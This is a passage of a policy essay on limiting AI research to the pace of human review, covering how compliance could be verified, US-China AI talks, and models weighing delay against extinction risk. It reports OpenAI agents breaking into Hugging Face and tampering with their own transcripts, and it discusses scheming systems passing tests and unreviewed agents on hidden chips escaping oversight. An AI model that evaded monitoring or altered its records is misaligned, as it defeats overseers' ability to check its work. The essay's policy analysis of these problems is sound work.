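Scher replies that having an idea takes far fewer resources than showing that it works at full size. People in the industry report that many methods look good in small experiments but disappoint in large models. He also cites research finding that the benefits of several of the most important innovations varied with scale. On the same eight chips, an experiment ten thousand times as large would take about a century. To finish it in a month, a secret laboratory would need nearly 10,000 chips, which are much harder to hide.

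Barnett's result shows that states can't stop AI research by watching only large data centres. But it counts innovations without weighing how much each one improved the models, so it doesn't show that a small secret laboratory could keep up with the leading companies. Half of the innovations needed more computing power than the rest, and anyone who combined many small improvements would still have to test them together.

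A violator might therefore develop methods on hidden chips and then use those methods in large declared data centres. Scher proposes that inspectors, or their software, examine every large training run for previously unknown methods. A new method with no record of its development would be a reason to investigate. This check fails if the violator's hidden data centres are large enough for the final training as well.

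Under a review limit, the violator would have an easier excuse. Unreviewed AI agents running on hidden chips could discover an algorithm, and a researcher could then present it as her own idea for her colleagues to verify properly. From then on, the declared laboratory's records would be accurate. This would break a limit on all the agents' intermediate work, but not one that covered only the results a laboratory adopted. A limit on adopted results would be easier to inspect, but it would let unreviewed AI agents search for new methods at any speed.

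### How automation changes detection

A secret AI project used to need many experts. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people do work that matters to frontier AI, though the number could be lower or higher depending on who is included. Intelligence services could keep track of a group that size and notice when several well-known researchers stopped publishing or moved to the same town.

As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, so fewer are in a position to report it. Suppose each person on a project has a 1% chance each year of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that nobody reports it for a year is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. With ten people and a large number of AI agents, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Reporting by insiders, Scher's favourite method against covert projects, would then have about a 10% chance of exposing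 the project within a year, down from over 99%.

The threat of prison would also be less effective if AI did the research. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. His estimate depends on most researchers and investors obeying the law, but a project in which AI did the research might need only ten people willing to break it.

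In declared laboratories, however, automation could make inspection easier. Monitoring everything a human researcher reads, writes and says would be a severe intrusion, and it would still miss ideas she worked out in her head. Recording everything an AI agent does raises fewer moral and legal objections, and software can search the recordings. They would have to be stored where the agents couldn't reach them, since the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

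Whether automation helps inspectors or violators depends largely on how many chips are outside the monitored system. Scher considers unknown data centres the most difficult problem, especially if AI becomes good at research before states reach an agreement. A violator would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state with a strong intelligence service from stealing the model.

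Faster research would also give the inspectors less time, because they would have to discover a violation before the violator's lead became irreversible.

### What existing designs would limit

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement in 2025 that would halt the development of more capable general AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspect any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Companies could keep offering their existing models.

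Eight H100s are below that last threshold, so much of the research Barnett studied could escape the chip inspections. The draft therefore also restricts research that could advance frontier AI or make the agreement harder to enforce. Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower schemes quickly, but Scher says the technology for checking what chips run still needs significant development.

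A halt is simpler to police than a review limit. If large training runs are illegal, an inspector who finds one needs no further evidence. If they are legal after human review, the inspector also has to examine the review. But the draft allows a category of research under monitoring, and states could adapt that provision. A laboratory would register its AI research projects in advance and name the people who would check each one, so inspectors would know whom to interview. Registration wouldn't prevent a laboratory from also running an undeclared project.

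*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is about rules for AI development and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips. One such rule would require developers to evaluate a powerful model's risks before deploying it widely. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of compliance checks. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers.

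Several imperfect layers can be effective together. If each of the six missed a violation half the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only about 1.6% of the time. But their failures might well be related, because a government that controlled the building could both tamper with the devices and intimidate the staff. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

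The chip-based layers could enforce a quota on the chips that research agents use, as long as the laboratory was large. They couldn't show whether people had read the results, so any evidence of that would have to come from the people-based layers.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Ben Harack and colleagues, concluded that states could check compliance with many AI agreements without speculative technical advances. That is more encouraging for limits on computing power, which inspectors can measure, than for a limit based on human review speed, because better hardware doesn't reveal whether a reviewer understood what she approved.

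States may not have enough time to prepare. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If the monitoring devices were ready only after that, states would be installing them just as secret projects became hardest to find. This is a point in favour of Lifland's proposal to pause AI R&D first and negotiate during the pause, although countries would then have to keep to the pause before they could check on each other properly. States could instead begin with whistleblower protection, interviews and a count of chips, and add the technical checks as engineers finished them.

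### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI risks, but neither government has publicly proposed a limit on the pace of research. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two governments then agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

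The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two countries announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and meet again in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

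The incident channel would address the danger of one government mistaking an accident for an attack. Beijing might make that mistake if an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the calls (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

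If two governments were keeping a review limit, a channel like this might help them clear up false alarms. It wouldn't help either of them find a violation that the other wanted to hide, because each government would decide what to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a person's involvement. This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared rule about human review. However, it concerns military decisions, and the person involved might approve an AI's plan without examining it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough.

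In September, after American AI executives called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety standards, China's foreign ministry rejected the companies' calls for slower development and warned against spreading panic, as 凤凰网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) reported. The ministry said countries should promote open and inclusive AI that benefits everyone. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

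Xi's statement is compatible with a review limit but doesn't imply one, because a government can believe it has AI under control while its laboratories adopt work that nobody has read. The ministry's response is more direct evidence about pacing, and it also supports Bessent's argument against an American pause. China's refusal to slow down may partly reflect a suspicion that doing so would preserve the American lead.

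Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most the two countries could manage. Both judgements fit the dispute over chips, since an agreement would require China to disclose where its chips are to the United States, which is trying to restrict its supply.

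The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). Neither government appears to have published any results from it by early December. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

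Shared testing methods could give the United States and China a common way to describe dangerous capabilities, which they would need before agreeing on thresholds. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (财新网, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries' AI dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a more concrete subject than risk in general, and inspectors could check a released model more easily than a secret one. But such duties wouldn't limit AI research inside a laboratory.

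## What slower progress would cost in lost benefits

Even if the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping to a review limit, the limit would delay any benefits of faster research. Patients would die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped find sooner, and slower economic growth would keep some people poor for longer.

Amodei wants to slow AI progress, but he expects very large benefits from it. In his September essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The mathematician Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the central idea of Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. If that is right, a one-year delay would postpone ten years' worth of ordinary progress. These forecasts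 come from someone who sells AI, but he also advocates pacing, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits it would delay.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient can wait too long, though some waiting may be sensible if it means getting a better surgeon.

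### How much risk a year's delay must remove

About 60 million people die each year. If AI-driven advances would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a limit that postpones the advances by one year would lead to 6 million more deaths. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8 billion people, so cutting its probability by 0.075 percentage points would save 6 million lives on average (8 billion × 0.00075). If a year's delay reduces the risk by more than that, it prevents more deaths on average than it causes.

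If AI would prevent a share f of the D deaths each year and N people are alive, a delay of t years breaks even when it reduces the risk by f × D × t/N.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.0075 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 points |

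Someone who thinks a year of careful checking would cut the risk from 5% to 4% should accept the delay even if AI would prevent every death. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and thinks a year would reduce it by a tenth, or 0.05 percentage points, should accept the delay only if AI would prevent fewer than about 7% of deaths. So the disagreement is mostly about how much a year of checking would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

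If the advances need three years of unrestricted research, a review limit that cuts the pace by a quarter delays them by one year. A limit that cuts the pace by two-thirds, as in the earlier example with plentiful chips, delays them by six years. At 6 million lives a year, 36 million people would die because of the six-year delay, and it would have to reduce the risk by 0.45 percentage points to offset those deaths.

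The calculation counts all deaths equally, although many of the people AI might save are old. If each of the 6 million would gain ten years, the delay loses 60 million years of life. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years in total, so the break-even falls to about 0.02 points. But if AI would also greatly extend everyone's life, each person who died from either delay or extinction would lose more years, and the break-even could return to about 0.075 points.

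A delay might also prevent disasters short of extinction. A 7.5-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity would also save 6 million lives.

Delay does almost as much harm when the benefits arrive gradually. Suppose AI prevents 1% of deaths in its first year, 2% in its second, and so on up to 10%. If these benefits start a year late, about 600,000 more people die in each of the ten years, which again adds up to 6 million. Governments that value present lives above future ones would give the later deaths less weight, and other medical advances might prevent some of them anyway.

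### What changes if future generations count

The answer is very different for people who give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, assuming each star could support ten billion people.

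Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. He calculated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, which is 1/750,000 of the break-even reduction in the example with 6 million deaths.

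This conclusion depends on strong assumptions: that unborn people count as much as living ones, that humanity has a good chance of a very long future, and that the delay doesn't itself put that future at risk. It would also justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, which is why Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, think democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that governments don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

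### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In his 2026 paper Bostrom deliberately counts only existing people. His first model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

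(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of living for centuries, and nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom's second model therefore allows waiting. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should keep waiting as long as

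r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how much risk another year of safety work removes. The right side is roughly the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Suppose the starting risk, p, is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The left side is then about 2.1% and the right side about 1.9%, so waiting is barely worthwhile. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of about 8 months in this case. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and with 5% it is zero. If safety work makes no progress, launching immediately is best in the model even at a risk of 95%.

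The model overstates the losses from short delays. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.75% of the world's people die in a year, because most deaths come in old age. Using the lower figure for the first year reduces the risk above which waiting is worthwhile from about 19% to about 6%. The correction matters less for long delays, because today's population would grow old during them.

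Bostrom also varies how fast safety improves. He expects especially fast progress just after researchers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system and use it to help. He advises moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. A review limit on automated AI R&D that began today would slow the stage he wants to speed up. But Amodei argues that researchers can already learn a lot about alignment from current models, which suggests that some of this fast progress is possible now. If AI research became fully automated, a company might also pass the stage when a pause is most useful before anyone could agree to one.

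In another version of the model, Bostrom lets people decide when to launch based on test results. This did better than a fixed launch date in all eight of his scenarios, sometimes because people launched sooner and sometimes because they waited for a lower risk. That favours a review limit over a fixed waiting period. In the model, though, more dangerous systems are more likely to fail tests, which would not hold for a scheming system.

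### Who would gain from haste, and who would choose it

Delay harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. A society that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore have a reason to hurry. The argument assumes that these people would receive the benefits, but a poor patient in a country with few hospitals might wait many years for a treatment that rich countries already had.

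Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores future people and what living people want. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. This is a strong argument against a company or government taking that risk for everyone else, but patients who die because of a delay haven't consented to the delay either.

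Readers raised similar objections on the forum LessWrong. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from counting only existing people, not claiming that this view is correct. Another reader pointed out that the paper compares ordinary life with longevity and death but leaves out worse outcomes, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If such an outcome is at all likely, people should accept less risk than Bostrom's figures would justify.

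### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In his model, society chooses T, the number of years it uses a powerful AI. During those years, consumption per person grows at rate g, and each year carries a probability δ that everyone dies. If society survives, people keep the consumption level they have reached.

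Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. One more year of AI use gains g and costs δ × v. Society should therefore continue until

v = g/δ

Suppose AI produces 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, which is more than 6, so people should start using the AI. As they become richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and they should stop when this relative value, v, reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, so they should never start.

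In Jones's model, how long people should keep using the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

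In a second version, society takes the whole risk once, on the day it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting for different benefits:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

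If γ is 2 or 3, greater wealth alone justifies only a small gamble. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because extra years of life don't lose value in this model the way extra consumption does. The case against delay is therefore much stronger if AI would cure diseases than if it would mainly make people richer.

In Jones's model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. If AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as Bostrom's 2003 argument would suggest. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples. This is partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster.

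These figures also concern whether to take a gamble at all, rather than whether to limit progress to the speed of human review. Jones notes that waiting may be best if safety work can lower the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended his model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 found that some pause was best in certain cases that the original code had got wrong.

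Jones's numbers still allow a rough estimate of the harm from delaying growth by a year. Suppose AI would permanently raise growth from 2% to 10% without changing the death rate. Under his other assumptions, starting a year late is about as bad as adding 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk if γ is 1, 0.2 if it is 2, and 0.1 if it is 3. If AI only doubled growth to 4%, the delay would be equivalent to about 0.1 points with γ at 2. The lost growth could therefore matter as much as the 6 million deaths in the earlier example, though permanent 10% growth would be far outside any rich country's experience.

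Jones later estimated in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI would be worthwhile, even without counting future generations. If a country can reduce the risk this way, it has less need to slow AI progress.

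### Using the models that already exist

A limit on frontier research would slow improvement in the best models, but people could keep using today's models and spread them to more hospitals, companies and laboratories. IFP argues that its plan for moving resources out of the riskiest automated research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could use the freed chips and staff to spread existing models or develop specialised tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

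Suppose existing models could eventually deliver half of the benefit in the earlier example. A one-year delay at the frontier would then result in 3 million deaths instead of 6 million. If the extra staff and chips also brought the existing models' half forward by six months, they would save 1.5 million lives. The net loss would be 1.5 million lives, and the delay would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.02 percentage points to offset it.

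The argument is weakest in assuming that a review limit would shift resources from developing new AI to spreading the use of existing AI. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, most of the freed computing power went to training other models. A review limit would do little for adoption unless governments also made it more attractive, for example by paying for AI in public hospitals. Many AI researchers could also do little about a hospital's old record systems or its shortage of nurses.

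Diffusion can't provide the largest benefits that Amodei and Bostrom expect, either. Bostrom's 1,400-year lives would need something far beyond today's models. People who expect superintelligence to end ageing will therefore see a frontier limit as a much greater loss than people who expect little from it.

### Waiting for trials and construction

New medicines need clinical trials, and new factories and power stations take years to build. If these steps would delay the benefits anyway, slower AI research might hardly matter. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly reduce death rates, since treatments must pass long trials and then reach patients around the world.

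Even when trials take years, a delay in discovering a drug delays patients' access to it by the same amount. A drug that needs ten years of testing reaches patients in 2037 if researchers discover it in 2027, and in 2038 if they discover it in 2028.

People may lose little from slower AI progress when they already have more ideas than they can test or build. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and 300 promising candidates are already waiting. If AI produced no new candidates for a year, hospitals could still run all 100 trials. Patients would lose only the extra benefit of any better drugs that AI might have found. The same applies to construction if builders already have more designs than they can complete. Governments could also use the year to pay for more trials, which would help patients whether or not AI research resumed at full speed.

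How much a limit on AI progress would delay treatments depends on whether a field is short of ideas or short of ways to test them. The delay would probably be longer where researchers have no good candidates, as with some rare diseases, than where they have hundreds.

### Other dangers during the delay

People would also remain exposed to pandemics, wars and other disasters that advanced AI might help to prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares these dangers with the risk of deploying AGI. In the model, it is worth delaying deployment roughly as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the other dangers add. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational to accept.

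If other catastrophes had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, and advanced AI would halve that chance, each year of delay would add 0.05 percentage points of risk. Adding the 0.075 points for lost treatments, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by 0.125 points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is much more likely than this should be less willing to wait.

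Advanced AI could also make some of these dangers worse. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. A halt at that level could leave the world exposed to those risks for longer, without the stronger AI that might help with defence. If the limit came earlier, people would face weaker systems and have more time to prepare. Companies could also keep using AI to improve vaccines and fix software vulnerabilities if the limit covered only research on AI itself.

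### Limiting AI research or all AI-driven science

The benefits lost to a review limit depend heavily on which research it covers. Suppose a biology laboratory has an AI system that proposes 1,000 experiments a day, and its scientists can check 50. A limit on automated AI R&D alone would let the laboratory use all the proposals, but it would have to wait longer for a better model. A limit on all AI-driven science would hold it to 50 experiments a day. But if the laboratory only had enough equipment for 40, even the broader limit would not slow it down.

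In the example where existing models could deliver half of the benefits, a limit on AI research that delayed the other half by a year would result in 3 million additional deaths. A limit on all AI-driven science that delayed all of the benefits by a year would result in 6 million. The broader limit would add little protection against an intelligence explosion, because using AI to design heart drugs doesn't produce more capable AI. Limiting science outside AI research would make more sense where the research itself is dangerous, such as work that could make a virus spread more easily.

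Even a broad limit need not require a person to follow every step of the AI's reasoning. A well-run clinical trial lets doctors accept or reject a drug without relying on the AI's claims, so regulators could count the trial as human verification. The limit would then add little delay, because new drugs already go through trials. The delay would be longer in fields with no independent test of the result, because someone would have to read the AI's work.

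Regulators would also have to decide what counts as AI research. A laboratory that trains a better protein model may invent a training method that also improves general-purpose models. Limiting that work would delay some medicines, but exempting it would let an AI company avoid the limit by opening a biology department and doing some of its AI research there.

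## How a limit would shift the balance of power

If the United States and China both kept a review limit, patients in both countries would wait longer for new treatments. If only one kept it, that country would also risk being overtaken by the other, which could use better AI to strengthen its armed forces. If neither kept it, each might fear that the other was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, and might attack to prevent it.

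### If only one country slows down

A small lead in AI research would probably become a military advantage first in cyberspace, where skilled people are scarce. According to CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, rather than the decisive one many experts expected, because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI could make cyber operations much more important in a conflict, mainly by easing this shortage of expert labour.

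If a sophisticated attack takes 5,000 hours of expert work, a unit of 100 experts who each work 2,000 hours a year can prepare 40 such attacks a year. If AI does 90% of the work, the same unit can prepare 400. Sulmeyer also names two obstacles that AI may not reduce as much: the difficulty of predicting what an attack will do, and complex secrecy rules. Ten times as many attacks could therefore have much less than ten times the effect.

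A country could lose this kind of advantage quickly. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months and that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. At that rate, the best American models are about three times as capable as the best Chinese ones. If American research stopped while China's continued at the same pace, Chinese models would catch up in eight months and be twice as capable as American ones five months later. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China already has models with frontier cyber skills or will have them in slightly less than a year. Even if the United States slowed its research, it could use its existing models to fix security weaknesses in that time.

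*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two larger dangers. A state might overpower its rivals even while nuclear weapons still deterred an all-out attack, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. Or it might defeat nuclear deterrence, by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

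*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts AI could disarm a nuclear power, because even a superintelligence would find countermeasures hard to overcome. Simple arithmetic supports his view. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 99% of them. If a missile defence has a 90% chance of stopping each of the three that survive, there is still a 27% chance that at least one gets through, and few governments would accept that risk of losing a city.

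If a government slowed down alone, its safety would depend on Fearon's view being right. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that some forms of restraint could help authoritarian states, and in the extreme case give them permanent military and economic dominance. He supports preparing to slow down, but doesn't think concern about extinction makes this danger negligible.

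### Widening the American lead first

IFP wants the United States to extend its lead so that it has time to slow down if automated AI R&D becomes dangerous. American companies could then move computing power from automated research to safety work without falling behind. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the United States has access to only about ten times as much. IFP attributes this gap to approved chip sales, smuggling, chips made for intermediaries in other countries, and Chinese companies' use of cloud services abroad.

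| Measure | How it would help | IFP's estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them | Could raise the computing advantage to well over 100 times | Adds several months to the lead |
| Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on American models' answers | Rivals would have to do more of the expensive training themselves | Adds about seven months |
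| Protecting model weights from theft | Rivals couldn't copy a finished model | Keeps the existing lead from disappearing |

IFP thinks that in the best case, the American lead could grow from eight months to more than two years. If the United States worked at half speed while China kept today's pace, China would need about four years to catch up, instead of the 16 months it would need with today's lead. This best case is optimistic because seven of the added months come from an estimate by American industry, and chip controls would have to add about nine more to reach two years.

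Better algorithms would also reduce the advantage. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years. A developer with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would reduce these periods to about one and two years.

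Widening the lead could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The United States would be asking China to accept a limit just after trying to put it two years behind, which would strengthen any suspicion that the limit was meant to preserve the American lead. Trying to pull further ahead could also provoke China into racing to superintelligence, if Rendall and colleagues are right that it isn't yet bent on doing so. They advise the United States not to provoke such a race.

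IFP argues that a larger lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. It also recommends using the existing dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance. Companies from both countries signed the same safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, so some common ground exists.

But leverage leads to an agreement only if Washington is willing to trade some of its advantage, for example by relaxing some chip controls in return for inspections. IFP also wants Congress to write several controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away. Protecting model weights is easier to combine with diplomacy, because it doesn't take away anything China could openly claim as its own.

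### If every country slows down

A shared limit might preserve the current ranking of countries, as a common rule could among companies. If the United States and China both worked at half speed, China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach the level the United States has today. The leader might welcome this, but a follower would see that it had agreed to stay behind for longer.

A follower could still prefer the limit to an open race. Carlsmith points out that even a country unconvinced by warnings about misaligned AI has a reason to stop a rival from making a sudden bid for military supremacy. China might prefer a fixed gap of eight months to one that automated research could widen to several years.

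Limiting AI research to the speed of human review could also change how countries rank, because it would make people more important relative to chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries with more AI chips to gain economic power, since AI agents in effect turn capital into labour. But if the United States had ten times as many chips as China and the same number of qualified reviewers, a review limit would let both countries use the same amount of AI research, and the United States would lose much of the benefit of its chips.

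The US government might therefore prefer a cap on capability growth, which could preserve its lead, while the Chinese government might prefer limiting progress to human review speed. Nobody has counted how many people in each country could verify frontier AI research, so either government might be wrong about which rule would favour it.

The approval process could also reduce the leader's advantage. Carlsmith writes that a company can show its algorithms to a domestic regulator with some confidence that competitors won't see them. But an international body would probably employ people from rival states, and the leader would expect them to pass on what they learned. He thinks the leading country might have to give up most of its advantage in algorithms to make joint approvals work. Each country could instead approve its own research, but rivals would then have less reason to trust the approvals.

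### The power to enforce the limit

Whoever decides whether a company has complied with the limit gains power over the whole industry. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every developer except one it favoured. A review limit would make this easy because verification is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose each stage of research takes a month. If officials approve a favoured company's checks at once but make its competitor wait another month each time, the favoured company works twice as fast.

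The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, which shows that a government may use its powers against a developer that displeases it. Congress could make favouritism harder by requiring published standards, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. But these protections would limit how long an honest reviewer could delay a worrying project, so Congress would have to let officials extend a deadline if they gave their reasons.

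Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulators than about international enforcement. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve research without owning the resulting models. There is no similar neutral authority between countries. A single state or coalition might enforce the limit through its own military superiority, perhaps using more powerful AI than it allowed others to build.

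The surveillance needed to find secret laboratories would add to the enforcer's power. To prevent abuse, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making their operations transparent and setting dates when their powers expire. Expiry dates protect against permanent control, but rivals might prepare to race as soon as the limit ended.

Open-weight developers have a particular reason to distrust a limit that the leading companies help to write. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't ensure that everyone who downloads the model has people check its work. A law that made the developer responsible for every user's compliance would in effect ban open-weight models, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones. Officials such as Ferguson and Sacks have already accused the leading companies of seeking protection from competition, and critics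 could add that these companies want protection from free models that take customers from paid ones.

Such a rule could be justified even though the companies have an interest in it. Someone could use an open model to automate AI research outside the limit, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that terrorists could use one to make weapons. But Chan and colleagues also think the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. Congress could reduce the conflict by applying the limit to anyone who runs large-scale automated AI R&D, whether with an open or a closed model. Small developers could then still publish their models, but other laws would have to address the danger from weapons.

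### If nobody slows down

Unrestricted AI research could also concentrate power, starting inside a single company. IFP warns that the models a company uses internally could become far more capable than any the public can use. If a company keeps each new model to itself for three months, outsiders are three months of progress behind at today's pace. If research ran ten times as fast, the same delay would put them behind by what is now 30 months of progress.

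The company could use the gap to outcompete other businesses, break into their computers or influence officials. IFP calls these risks speculative but notes that companies have abused large advantages before. In the 17th century the Dutch East India Company secured a monopoly on nutmeg by killing, enslaving or driving out most of the people of the Banda Islands.

Governments could concentrate power in a similar way. Chan and colleagues explain that legislatures, courts and rival states can restrain a leader only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre them. As AI takes over state functions, a leader would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. A review limit would preserve some of the need for cooperation in AI research. A company that wanted to build a system for an illegal purpose would need approval from human reviewers, who might refuse or report the work.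 The company could still choose loyal reviewers, so outside scrutiny would also matter.

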